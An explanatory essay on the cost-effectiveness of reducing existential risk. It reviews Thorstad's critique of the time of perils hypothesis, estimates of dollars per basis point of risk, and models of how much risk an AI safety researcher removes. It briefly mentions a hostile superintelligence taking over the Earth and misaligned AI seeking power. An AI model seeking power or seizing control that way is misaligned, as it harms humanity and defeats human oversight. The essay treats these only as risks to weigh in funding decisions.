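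This result does not apply to AI, though. Biological risk is a tiny share of the total in this model, while Ord puts the risk from AI at about 10% this century. If total risk is 20%, Thorstad's formula implies that a $250 billion programme that removed 1% of the AI risk, in this century only, would cost $50 per year of life, making it twice as cost-effective as his benchmark. After correcting for background risk, AI safety no longer has an astronomical advantage, and whether it still beats malaria nets depends on how much risk the money removes.

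Thorstad's remaining objection is that longtermists count the people a region could support when they should count the people likely to live there. Birth rates are falling nearly everywhere. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even with no extinction risk. With 30 billion future lives, reducing extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) would save 3 million lives in expectation.

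Space settlement would change this, but how much depends heavily on its speed. Thorstad uses a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which people spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, spending $1 million on trying to reduce extinction risk is better than spending it on global health if the later risk is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers instead take a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on, the later risk has to be below about 0.15% per century.

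Human birth rates are a poor guide to the growth of digital populations, because developers could design digital minds to multiply. Thorstad accepts this and says it might lead longtermists to favour the safety of digital populations over that of human ones. He leaves readers to judge this implication.

### Why risk might fall

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a short time of perils and finds each too weak:

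- **Wisdom.** Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wise enough to handle its technology. Thorstad finds few details of how. He grants that a united world would care more about global risks than separate nations do. But even for a nation with only 5% of the world's people, unity would multiply the number of people it protects by 20, and the hypothesis needs far more than that.
- **Wealth.** In a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they move workers into safety until risk falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this one of the best arguments available. He replies that the main dangers come from new technology, with consumption playing a smaller part, and that the model assumes societies spend the ideal amount on safety, which nobody believes they do now.
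- **Space.** Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000 this century, and a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would hardly be stopped by a settlement on Mars.

*High risk, low reward* mentions in a footnote that advanced AI might end the time of perils, but sets the question aside as too large for one paper. This possibility matters most here, and many people who work on AI risk believe this version of the hypothesis. They think an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably does what people want, could block engineered pandemics, stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, and help people settle space. Part of the danger may also be limited to the transition to advanced AI. If the first AI systems able to overpower humanity turn out to be safe, the risk of getting that step wrong does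 not return each century.

AI could also make later centuries more dangerous. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which AI speeds up economic growth but does not reduce existential risk, which rises slowly as consumption grows. In this scenario, extinction is eventually certain, and faster growth brings it sooner.

### Eighteen premises

*Charting the precipice*, published by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in October 2023, looks at the AI version most closely. In it, David Bernard breaks the case for the overwhelming importance of reducing AI risk into 18 premises. Some concern the danger now, such as whether misaligned AI will seek power. Others concern whether that danger will end: that an aligned AI can solve the other existential risks, that it stays aligned indefinitely, and that no bad actor ever controls it. The rest are about whether the future will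 be good and how to value it.

Bernard thinks a low credence that all 18 premises hold is reasonable, and suggests that anyone who relies on them alone must be comfortable acting on a probability below 1%. If the premises were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all of them held would be 0.00038%. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%. He warns against taking these numbers seriously, because some premises may be unnecessary and many are correlated. For example, an AI that can prevent pandemics can probably also stop a rival AI.

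If each of the 18 premises has a 90% probability, the product is 15%, so the result mostly reflects how optimistic the estimator felt. The method also covers more than Thorstad's question, which is whether extinction risk will fall. Several premises, such as the absence of terrible suffering among farmed animals, have nothing to do with that question. A person can reasonably think a fall in extinction risk is much more likely than all 18 premises being true.

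Bernard's colleague Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, rebuilt the model in years instead of centuries and ran 20 combinations of risk and growth. His "basis point" is a relative cut, 0.01% of whatever the risk is, so his figures can't be compared with those above. If its effects last five years, such a cut is worth 0.0005 years of the present world's value under constant risk and constant value. Assuming a time of perils raises that to 0.009 years, and adding cubic growth raises it to about 55,000 years. A second dangerous period later reduces the value by only about a fifth. The growth assumption therefore matters far more than the time of perils, and an outside review, *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, points out that the series never examines how realistic fast growth is.

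### A small credence in a very safe future

Most people who reply to Thorstad concede that the hypothesis is uncertain, but argue that some chance of its being true is enough to keep the value of reducing risk high. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the example above, in which risk falls to 0.1% after this century, and a 90% chance to a constant 20% risk per century. Reducing this century's risk by one basis point is then worth 0.1 × 0.1v + 0.9 × 0.0005v, or about 0.01v, which is about 21 times its value under constant risk. If they give the example a 1% chance instead, the reduction is worth only about three times its value under constant risk.

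The reply becomes much stronger if later risk could be lower still. In the comments on the Rethink Priorities version of Muñoz Morán's report, one reader cites a guess by Carl Shulman that long-run risk will be one in a million per century. If risk fell that far after this century, reducing this century's risk by a basis point would be worth 100v. A 1% credence in this is enough to give an expected value of 1v, or 10 billion lives, the same as Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate.

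Another comment on the same report criticises Muñoz Morán's floor for later risk, which is 1 in 10,000 per year by default. That floor leaves humanity a 10^-43 chance of lasting a further million years, which is close to assuming that no advanced civilisation can be long-lived. A third suggestion is to treat the constant risk per century as unknown, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 1/(n + 1). The risk this century is 50%, far worse than Thorstad's 20%, but the expected number of future centuries is infinite, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. The infinite total comes from the possibilities in which the risk is close to zero. Thorstad's formula gives a small expected future only because it treats the risk as known to be 20% in every century.

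In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that reducing risk now remains enormously valuable despite later risks. He supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable at all, and a 10% chance that humanity, once saved from one catastrophe, avoids every other before reaching that point. Together these assumptions cut the value of reducing risk by a factor of 100. He considers that cut negligible against Bostrom's figure of 10^52 lives, even if the figure has only a 0.01% chance of being right. He adds that a civilisation that lasted only 10,000 years could still create enormous value if it produced vast numbers of happy digital minds in that time.

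In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad calls this kind of answer the "nontrivial probability gambit". He argues that claims like the time of perils hypothesis are implausible to begin with and that longtermists have not produced enough evidence for them. It is fair to demand evidence from someone who simply asserts a 1% or 10% chance. The objection is harder to sustain against much smaller probabilities. To cancel 10^52 lives, Thorstad needs a probability so small that he would have to be almost certain about the next billion years, and his own evidence does not support that either. Whether anyone should act on such tiny probabilities is a separate question about decision rules.

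David Thorstad's criticisms still had no settled answer by May 2025, when Mathers (2025) posted *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Mathers also asks whether any leading organisation has replied officially, and notes that longtermists may have missed factors that would raise their population estimates and that Thorstad has probably not looked as hard for those.

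One of the comments under Bentham's Bulldog's post points out that this reply requires a further assumption. The original case for reducing existential risk needed only a dangerous technology and a large future. The repaired case also needs that technology, used well, to permanently remove nearly every other danger. A donor who doubts that AI will ever be so powerful has no reason to accept this, and can count only the value of protecting people alive now and perhaps a few generations after them. Thorstad's argument does little to reduce that value.

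## What it costs to lower existential risk by one basis point

For a donor who counts only people alive now, the break-even price of lowering existential risk by one basis point is about $4 billion, however dangerous later centuries are. This doesn't establish whether AI safety work can lower risk at that price. Since 2021, about ten people have estimated what a basis point costs or how much to pay for one, and their figures run from about $5 million to $70 billion. The figures differ partly because the estimators disagree about the facts, and partly because many of them were measuring different things in dollars per basis point.

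### Three questions in one unit

NunoSempere separates three questions that a figure in dollars per basis point can answer:

1. How much is survival worth? NunoSempere suggests valuing a year of life at $50,000 to $100,000 or more. If an extinction costs each person 40 years, as Bostrom estimated, the 800,000 lives in a basis point are worth $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion.
2. What price would match the best global health charity? This is the $4 billion break-even price.
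3. What does the cheapest available work cost? The answer is the cost of the best project that still needs money, divided by the risk that it removes.

All three answers can be correct, just as NunoSempere's headphones could be worth $6,000 and cost less than $500. A donor choosing between malaria nets and AI safety needs to know the price at which reducing existential risk would do as much good per dollar as the nets, while one who has already settled on existential risk only needs to know what the cheapest available work costs.

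A sensible buyer with enough money would keep buying until the price of the next basis point equaled its worth, so the questions would have the same answer. Effective altruist donors have too little money for that and have to stop long before the price gets that high. In 2021, people discussing these prices put the donors' wealth at up to $50 billion, which would buy two and a half basis points at $20 billion each.

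People still confuse how much it would be worth spending to reduce AI risk with how much risk each dollar removes. The forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (October 2025) presents Jones's result on the first question. ("Ooms" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.) One reader objected that the summary left out the second. Without that figure, a donor can't tell whether the next grant is any good, even if actual spending is far below the worthwhile amount.

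### The answers to Zhang's question

Linch Zhang, then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, asked the forum question in November 2021 that Khorton answered with $3.5 billion and NunoSempere with $70 billion. Both answers compared existential risk with global health. Most of the others tried to estimate what funders should pay at the margin, given the available projects and money.

Zhang himself was comfortable funding work that reliably removed a basis point of existential risk for $100 million, or up to about $300 million if the opportunity was urgent. At $1 billion he leaned slightly against funding the work itself but would pay for research into it, and far above $10 billion he was against funding it at all. He started from an unnamed project that people had become willing to fund within a few years, despite learning little new about it. He then adjusted for his own fondness for the project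 and for how much money he expected donors to have later. In 2022 he added that the numbers were off the cuff and that he saw more reasons to raise them than to lower them. He also worried about other people building on them, and at least one person did so.

Oliver Habryka, who also made grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, gave a gut estimate of about $1 billion per basis point, and probably more at the margin. He thought the projects then getting money were definitely cheaper than that, but he doubted they could grow much without losing their cost-effectiveness. He also thought the field had plenty of money and was short of other things.

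William Kiely did the calculation backwards, starting from a belief about how good the grants were:

1. By GiveWell's estimate at the time, $4,250 given to a very good charity does as much good as saving a young child's life.
2. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, expected donations to the Long-Term Future Fund to do perhaps 10 to 100 times as much good as donations to a global health fund. Kiely assumed that the health fund was as good as the charity in step 1.
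3. So $4,250 given to the Long-Term Future Fund does as much good as saving 10 to 100 lives.
4. One basis point of extinction risk is 800,000 lives, and saving them at $4,250 each would cost $3.4 billion.
5. Dividing by 100 and by 10 gives **$34 million to $340 million** per basis point.

Kiely told readers that this was the wrong way to find the answer. The result is not evidence that the Long-Term Future Fund beats malaria nets, because step 2 assumes that it does. Step 3 also counts only present lives, and Todd may have had future people in mind. If his 10 to 100 times already included 10^14 future lives, Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, the same arithmetic would give $425 billion to $4.25 trillion per basis point. Even with so high a multiple, the fund would then be removing hardly any risk.

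Simon Skade asked how much more dangerous the next century would be if effective altruism lost some of its money, which he put at $50 billion. With all the money, he guessed a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. Without the last $2 billion he guessed 10.13%, and $2 billion for 13 basis points is $154 million each. His other guesses show how he expected returns to fall:

| Money lost | Risk of catastrophe | Average price of the lost basis points |
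|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 10.13% | $154 million |
| $10 billion | 10.8% | $125 million |
| $20 billion | 12% | $100 million |
| $50 billion | 17% | $71 million |

On these guesses, the next basis point costs more than twice as much as the average one. A donor deciding where to give this year needs to know the cost of the next basis point rather than the average.

Another respondent, Zach Stein-Perlman, found that his answer depended on how he framed the question. When he asked himself what sum he felt sure could buy a basis point, he answered $50 million. He then imagined taking $100 million from existing organisations in exchange for one basis point, and found he would refuse. His figure fell to about $25 million for well-directed money and $50 million for the money funders actually spend. He suspected that other people's answers were too high for the same reason.

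Vasco Grilo (2022), in *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund*, collected several of these answers to see whether climate charities could compete, and added an anonymous estimate of $100 million to $10 billion. The agreement among respondents is weaker evidence than it looks, because they knew one another's numbers, the same funders and the same grants, and none of them had measured a reduction in risk.

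### Two hundred trillion dollars per world saved

The highest price from a funder came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who estimated "$200 trillion per world saved" in a January 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours. That is $20 billion per basis point ($200 trillion / 10,000). The gap between this and his own estimate confused Zhang, since Open Philanthropy's actual grants seemed to imply a much lower price.

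Cotra was estimating how much good Open Philanthropy's "last dollar" would do, meaning the least valuable grant it would make before its money ran out. A funder that knows this can turn down anything worse today and save the money. Open Philanthropy also wanted to know whether its longtermist side could usefully spend the whole fortune if it got all of it. So the researchers looked for something that could absorb billions without being far-fetched, and chose research into faster responses to new pathogens. They deliberately made the estimate conservative, so it is a lower bound on how much good longtermist money could do and therefore an upper bound on the price of reducing existential risk by one basis point.

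The estimate was not for AI risk, which Cotra said in the interview seemed more cost-effective to work on at the time. Cotra (2021) wrote in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the forum about a week later, that she was still trying to work out how much AI risk the last longtermist dollar could remove. Asked what she would do with $10 billion, she said that there weren't $10 billion worth of opportunities she would be excited to fund then, and that she expected better ones later.

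Even as a ceiling, $20 billion per basis point is less impressive than some people thought. One participant in the 2021 discussion said it was still far more cost-effective than GiveWell's charities. But Zhang divided it by 800,000 lives and got $25,000 per life, about five times what a malaria charity needs to save one. The participant conceded that the pathogen research compares favourably only if future people also count.

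### Thresholds from money and manpower

NunoSempere wrote the threshold paper for SoGive, a charity evaluator, and posted it to the forum a few years later, in July 2026. Nobody can run a trial to test whether a project saves the world, so NunoSempere recommends estimating observable results, such as useful research papers, and checking each project against thresholds that would make the decision obvious.

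The lowest threshold comes from dividing all the money available for reducing existential risk by the total risk. NunoSempere estimated the money at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30% over roughly the next century. Spending $6.7 billion to remove a 14.5% risk, both near the middle of their ranges, would allow at most $4.6 million for each of the 1,450 basis points. The full simulation gives a mean of **$5.4 million**, with a range of $1.5 million to $13.2 million. A project that removes a basis point at this price would be well worth funding.

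The calculation isn't based on any actual project, though, so it doesn't show that anyone can lower the risk by one basis point for $5.4 million. That figure is the price per basis point at which the donors' money would be just enough to eliminate the risk. If the donors had more money, that price would be higher, even if the available projects were the same.

The highest threshold is based on the most that humanity could do. NunoSempere imagines a giant Manhattan Project that employs 10 million to 100 million people, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, for 5 to 50 years, and lowers the risk from 100% to zero. The middle of those ranges gives a total of about $32 trillion. Divided by 10,000 basis points, that is about **$3 billion** per basis point, with a range of $400 million to $23 billion. NunoSempere would reject any project that costs more than this per basis point without further study,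 because it could not solve the problem even with most of humanity's effort behind it.

A small group that cares more about the future than governments do could reasonably pay more, and NunoSempere admits that the limit doesn't strictly bind such a group. But two well-known figures exceed the limit, though both were meant to be cautious. Cotra's ceiling is $20 billion per basis point, and the AI safety spending that Greaves and MacAskill assume works out at $10 billion. At those prices, removing a 10% risk would cost $10 trillion to $20 trillion, far more than any donors have.

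The two headline numbers are also different kinds of average. The $5.4 million is a mean (the median is $4.2 million), and the $3 billion is a median (the mean is $6.6 billion). The choice between mean and median matters little for these two numbers but enormously for the remaining threshold.

### The AI safety benchmark

GiveWell compares charities with a programme that hands out cash. NunoSempere wanted a similar benchmark for existential risk, a project that could always take more money, and settled on technical AI safety research by talented newcomers, such as those trained by the MATS programme. The Long-Term Future Fund was a less suitable candidate because its results varied from year to year, its returns fell as it grew, and its managers spent only about an hour on each grant.

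The estimate treats the whole field as one project:

**price = (people × yearly cost of each × years worked) / basis points removed so far**

| Input | Low | High | High / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by the whole field | 1 basis point | 200 basis points | 200 |
| People in the field | 300 | 10,000 | 33 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 | $150,000 | 2.1 |
| Average years worked so far | 3 | 7 | 2.3 |

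At middle values for each input, the field's cost is about 1,700 people at $102,000 a year for 4.6 years, or roughly $800 million. NunoSempere's median price is $27 million per basis point, which matches that total if the field has removed about 30 basis points (0.3 percentage points) of existential risk. The published range is $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. The price would be $10.5 billion if every input took its worst value, but that combination is unlikely.

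At $27 million per basis point, saving one of the 8 billion people alive now costs about $33 in expectation. At $1.25 billion, it costs about $1,560, still less than GiveWell's top charities spend to save a life. So if the model is right, AI safety saves lives for less money than malaria nets across the whole published range, even without counting future generations.

The weak point is the estimate of how much risk the field has removed. NunoSempere reasoned that the effect was not completely insignificant, so it must be above 0.01%, and that it was definitely below 5%, so 2% seemed a reasonable upper limit. Unlike the other ranges, this one could not be narrowed with payrolls, head counts or any other record. A sceptic who thinks the field has removed only a hundredth of a basis point would calculate a price of $80 billion per basis point from the same spending, and the model contains no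 evidence against that view. NunoSempere preferred to guess the effect of the whole field because it is large enough to have intuitions about, which is a fair reason, but it only makes the guess easier to make.

SoGive's editors doubted all four inputs. They suspected the field might have removed more risk than assumed, with fewer people and much shorter careers, all of which would lower the cost per basis point. They also thought each person might cost more, which would raise it.

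The benchmark is also an average over past work, so it may not reflect what donors get by funding future work. NunoSempere argues that MATS selects and trains people well enough to match or beat the field's average. That may be true, but Skade's guesses show how much the cost of the next basis point can differ from the average. The model also leaves out any harm the field has done by drawing attention to AI.

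### Why the mean is thousands of times the median

NunoSempere's summary gives the benchmark a median of $26.7 million per basis point and a mean of $93.8 billion, about 3,500 times as much. The mean is so much higher because the price is the money spent divided by the risk removed, so it grows without limit as the risk removed approaches zero.

Suppose the field has cost $800 million and there are 100 equally likely cases. In 99 of them, it lowered existential risk by 30 basis points, at a cost of about $27 million per basis point. In the last case, it lowered the risk by a ten-thousandth of a basis point, which works out to $8 trillion per basis point. The median cost per basis point is about $27 million, but the mean is about $80 billion, and almost all of it comes from the one case in which the field barely lowered the risk.

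The mean depends heavily on the choice of probability distribution. If all four inputs were lognormal, meaning bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the mean would be only about seven times the median. But for probabilities, NunoSempere often uses beta distributions. A beta distribution fitted to a range as wide as 0.01% to 2% puts so much weight near zero that the true mean price is infinite. The $93.8 billion then probably reflects the most extreme cases that happened to come up in one run of the simulation, and another run could give a very different number.

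A donor who wants to maximise expected value can invert the ratio and calculate how much risk a fixed sum removes on average. In the example with 100 cases, the useless case then counts as roughly zero and barely affects the result. In NunoSempere's table, $1 million removes 0.136 basis points on average, or one basis point per $7.4 million. The same model therefore gives $7.4 million, $27 million or $93.8 billion per basis point, depending on the average used. The $7.4 million figure is the right one for an expected-value calculation, but it depends heavily on the lucky cases in which a small field removed a great deal of risk.

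### The figures side by side

Grilo also cites two papers by David Denkenberger that estimate how much AI safety research would reduce existential risk after the field has spent $3 billion. One gives a range of 0.08 to 50 basis points per $1 billion, and the other gives 0.2 to 100. The table converts these ranges into costs per basis point.

| Estimate | Date | $ million per basis point | Method |
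|---|---|---|---|
| Khorton | 2021 | 3,500 | 7 billion present lives at $5,000 each |
| NunoSempere, forum answer | 2021 | 70,000 or more | Steady population, discounted |
| Zhang | 2021 | 100 to 1,000 | Judgement, starting from one project |
| Habryka | 2021 | 1,000 | Gut estimate |
| Kiely | 2021 | 34 to 340 | Backwards from an assumed advantage over global health |
| Skade | 2021 | 154 | Guessed risk if donors lost $2 billion |
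| Stein-Perlman | 2021 | 25 to 50 | Judgement, tested by imagining the trade in reverse |
| Cotra | 2021 | 20,000 at most | Conservative estimate for pathogen research |
| Denkenberger | 2021 | 20 to 12,500 | Model of AI safety research beyond $3 billion |
| Denkenberger | 2022 | 10 to 5,000 | The same, in a later paper |
| Anonymous, in Grilo | 2022 | 100 to 10,000 | Judgement |
| NunoSempere, lowest threshold | Posted 2026 | 5.4 | All available money / all the risk |
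| NunoSempere, AI safety benchmark | Posted 2026 | 27 (1.8 to 1,250) | Past cost of the field / guessed risk removed |
| NunoSempere, highest threshold | Posted 2026 | 3,000 (400 to 23,000) | Largest imaginable world project |

Only the benchmark and Denkenberger's two ranges are estimates for AI safety work specifically. Each of those ranges spans a factor of 500 or more.

NunoSempere also quotes a cost of $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point from the default settings of Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model. This can't be right as stated, because those settings are a 0.6% reduction in risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, which is $133 million to $333 million per basis point.

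### What has changed by 2026

The estimate of available money is the most outdated. NunoSempere's range of $3 billion to $15 billion assumed that Open Philanthropy had about $10 billion and that there might be a few other funders. Since then, people connected with effective altruism have come to hold valuable shares in the AI company Anthropic. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, puts this capital at $27 billion to $76 billion after adjusting for risk, based on a company valuation of $380 billion. That is a rough guess about private shares, which their owners may never sell or give away.

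If the guess is anywhere near right, though, the lowest threshold rises about sevenfold, to between $30 million and $40 million. That would exceed the $27 million benchmark, so a project could pass NunoSempere's most demanding test while doing worse than ordinary AI safety research. The prices that Zhang and Habryka would accept should rise too, since both considered how much money donors had. More money also tends to use up the cheap opportunities, so the actual price of the next basis point has probably risen.

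The field has grown too. NunoSempere's head count starts from an 80,000 Hours estimate of 100 to 800 full-time workers in 2022, and the paper already notes that interest had risen since. In the model, a larger field raises the cost per basis point unless the risk it removes has grown in proportion, and the model cannot show whether it has. Kiely's calculation was about the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in 2026.

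Newer estimates in dollars per basis point are hard to find. *what is the expected value of working on ai safety*, from April 2026, estimates the value of a researcher's career instead. In the forum discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, one participant says public analyses are scarce because few people are good at this work, publishing criticism in a small field takes a thick skin, and big funders gain little by showing their calculations to outsiders. Manifund, a site where donors fund projects directly, has published a cost-effectiveness analysis of YouTubers who cover AI safety, but as of April 2026 it had no others on the way. NunoSempere, introducing the threshold paper, doubted that such work was still worth the effort, given how funding institutions behave.

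Some forecasters have turned to smaller questions. *using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) covers 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking money on July 31, 2026. The forecasters estimated each proposal's chance of achieving a chosen outcome if the donor gave nothing, part of the sum or all of it. The difference between the first and last estimates is the expected effect of the full donation, allowing for other donors who might step in. People can check later whether the outcomes happened, but converting them into basis points of existential risk still requires a guess like NunoSempere's 0.01% to 2%.

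## What one more AI safety researcher is estimated to achieve, and whether the work helps or harms

A student choosing a career usually has more time than money to give, so the useful figure is how much risk one more researcher would remove. Two forum posts, from 2023 and 2026, estimate this figure, and their answers differ by a factor of more than 800 for a field of the same size. Both posts assume that safety research can only lower the risk. Two readers of the 2026 post think this assumption is its main flaw.

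### Microdooms per career

The 2023 post, which measures a career's effect in microdooms, assumes that 350 people work on AI safety and that the ideal workforce is 100,000. It also assumes that a workforce of the ideal size would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points compared with having no field. In its model, returns diminish because the risk reduction grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, so going from 100 to 1,000 achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

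A field of n people then removes 0.2 × ln(n) / ln(100,000) of risk, and the effect of one more person is the slope of that curve:

**0.2 / (n × ln 100,000) = 0.2 / (350 × 11.51) = 0.0000496**

That is just under 50 microdooms, which the post rounds down to 49. At 8,000 present lives per microdoom, one career saves nearly 400,000 people in expectation.

Because n is in the denominator, each newcomer achieves less as the field grows. By September 2025 the field had about 1,100 people, roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in other roles. The same formula gives 16 microdooms per career for a field of that size and 1.7 for a field of 10,000. The post concludes that one more professional averts at least one microdoom on every model it tries, but on this model the figure falls below one when the field passes about 17,000 people.

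Under the formula, every doubling of the field removes 1.2 percentage points of risk. This implies that the first 350 people have already removed about 10 points, half of what 100,000 people could achieve and five times the upper limit in NunoSempere's benchmark for the whole field. If 10 points is too high, the estimate of 16 microdooms is too high by the same proportion.

A second model in the post drops diminishing returns and accounts for differences between researchers. It assumes that the 350 researchers have together lowered risk by 10 percentage points, and that their impact follows a Pareto distribution in which 10% of them account for 90% of the effect. The average researcher then averts 286 microdooms, but the median researcher averts only 31, and even one at the 90th percentile averts 269. A newcomer who expects to be typical should therefore use about a ninth of the average.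 A newcomer with no idea where they will rank can use the average, although most of it comes from the chance of turning out to be exceptional.

### A career priced in donations

Hazem Hassan, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to compare safety research with starting a company and giving the profits away. In *what is the expected value of working on ai safety*, he therefore estimated how much a person would have to give to GiveWell's charities to do as much good as one junior researcher. He chose inputs that he thought a sceptic would accept:

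1. **Risk.** The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%. Hassan attributed this to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. It lies between the 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 that a panel of successful forecasters gave in a 2023 study and the 3% that specialists gave.
2. **Effect of research.** Each doubling of all the safety research ever done removes 5% of the risk, or 0.0375 percentage points.
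3. **Amount of research.** The career starts in 2029 and ends around 2033, when Hassan supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, will arrive. Juniors produce less than the average researcher, so he counts each of the first two years as 0.3 and each later one as 0.7. The 3.6 years come to 2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.7 researcher-years, out of about 15,000 for the whole field. That is 0.000163 of a doubling.
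4. **Replaceability.** If this person took another job, someone else would do 70% of the work anyway, so only 30% counts.
5. **People at stake.** An AI catastrophe would cost 90 billion lives, most of them in the future.
6. **Price of a life.** GiveWell's charities save one for $4,000.

Multiplying the first five factors (0.0075 × 0.05 × 0.000163 × 0.3 × 90 billion) gives about 1,650 lives. Saving that many through GiveWell would cost $6.6 million. Hassan's published total is about twice that, at $13.6 million. The post doesn't explain the gap, but the spreadsheet behind it may use different settings.

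Hassan then adjusts for AGI's effect on the malaria charities. If AGI arrives and goes well, it may soon end malaria, and a child saved today would have survived anyway. If it goes badly, the child dies a few years later. He therefore estimates that a GiveWell donation does only 74% of the good it appears to do, so matching the career takes $13.6 million / 0.74 = $18.4 million. Spread over 3.6 years, this is the **$5.1 million a year** he gives as his main result.

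The figure of 90 billion lives comes from a calculation much like Thorstad's. With 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation of extinction from something other than AI, the expected number of future births is 165 billion. Hassan gives a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would be permanent, which reduces this to 82.5 billion, and adding the 8 billion people now alive brings the total to about 90 billion. If later risk were 20% per century, as in Thorstad's examples, the total would still be 38 billion. Michael Dickens, a researcher who helped build another model described below, called the approach clever because it gives future people some value without producing astronomical numbers.

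The estimated effect of research has much weaker support. Hassan says nobody has measured it, and he took the 5% from a comment on a 2022 forum post. The commenter had supposed 5–10% per doubling to show how such a calculation would work. Hassan admits that if today's research is useless for future systems, the true figure is near zero.

Hassan also argues, wrongly, that rejecting a career in AI safety requires holding many sceptical beliefs at once. The factors multiply, so one very small factor is enough. Even if every other input were right, someone who could donate $50,000 a year would do better to donate if each doubling of research removed less than about 0.05% of the risk. Hassan also miscalculates the effect of lowering this factor from 5% to 3%. He reports a result of $1 million a year, but multiplying the factors should give $3.1 million.

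Converted into microdooms for comparison with the other post, his inputs imply that one career removes 0.0075 × 0.05 × 0.000163 × 0.3 of risk, or 0.018 microdooms. The older, logarithmic model gives 16 for a field of 1,100. This is partly because doubling research removes 32 times as much risk in that model. It also doesn't adjust for short careers, inexperience or replaceability, which together account for a factor of about 27.

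Even 0.018 microdooms could be good value. It corresponds to about 147 people now alive, and if a junior researcher costs $100,000 a year, the 3.6 years cost $360,000. That is about $2,400 per life, somewhat less than GiveWell's charities need to save one, without counting anyone in the future. A donor who accepts this model and has $100,000 a year to give could match a researcher by paying for another one, if a good one is available, instead of giving the $5.1 million.

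### The wrong number

On May 18, 2026, about six weeks after the post appeared, a member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group had estimated the risk at 25% in 2022 and had never put it at 0.75%. Even the lowest individual forecast in the group was above 0.75%. Hassan had also cited a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast of AGI that does not exist. The group's actual forecast dates from January 2023.

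Hassan added a correction at the top and left the rest of the post unchanged. He could not remember where the 0.75% came from. He had used the AI model Claude to look for sources and thought he had probably not checked the number. Because other numbers might be wrong for the same reason, he now endorses the post only as an example of what sceptical assumptions imply.

With a risk of 25% and the calculator's other inputs unchanged, the result is 33 times as large, about $170 million a year instead of $5.1 million. The Samotsvety member thought that most of the other inputs looked reasonable, that an independent estimate came out in the same range as the corrected one, and that the original could still serve as a cautious estimate.

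That is a fair defence of the result, since the mistake made the career look less valuable than it should have. But Hassan had described his assumptions as modest, so a reader would have thought that he had looked at the evidence and chosen low estimates. He had not done this for the most important input. Errors like this are also hard to catch, because people who find a conclusion surprisingly strong tend to look for inputs that are too high. Several readers praised the calculation before anyone noticed that the number was wrong.

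Choosing low values also doesn't correct for what a model leaves out. Hassan chose a low risk and a low price for a life, but his calculation leaves out any chance that the research makes things worse, which is the most optimistic assumption possible about harm.

### Counting research instead of risk

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned models of its programmes for students and professionals that estimate how much useful research each one produces, rather than how much risk that research removes. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, from July 2023, measures research output in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with specially designed inputs).

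In a simple example, a $200,000 programme takes ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Because of the programme, they work on adversarial robustness for 58 years instead of something irrelevant to safety. Each student contributes 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

In the full models, a professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student counts as a tenth of a scientist. Research on hidden triggers in AI systems (trojans) counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness. Research done a year later is worth 20% less. For a scheme that paid undergraduates to do safety research, the estimate rose from 560 QARYs per $1 million to 18,000 after weighting for careers, ability and relevance. It then fell to 340 after adjusting for time, productivity and people leaving the field.

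| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Competition to detect trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at a machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
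| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| One talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

On these figures, a party is about 170 times as cost-effective as paying a talented scientist. A reader of the professional model calculated that each guest would have to contribute about half a QARY. The organisers had counted roughly everyone who stayed longer than five minutes. The total is high because many guests were professors, and the model assumes that the evening slightly changed what they worked on for years afterwards. Another reader asked where the size of that change came from and was told that people involved in the programmes had estimated it. The modellers said they would prefer to survey participants before and after.

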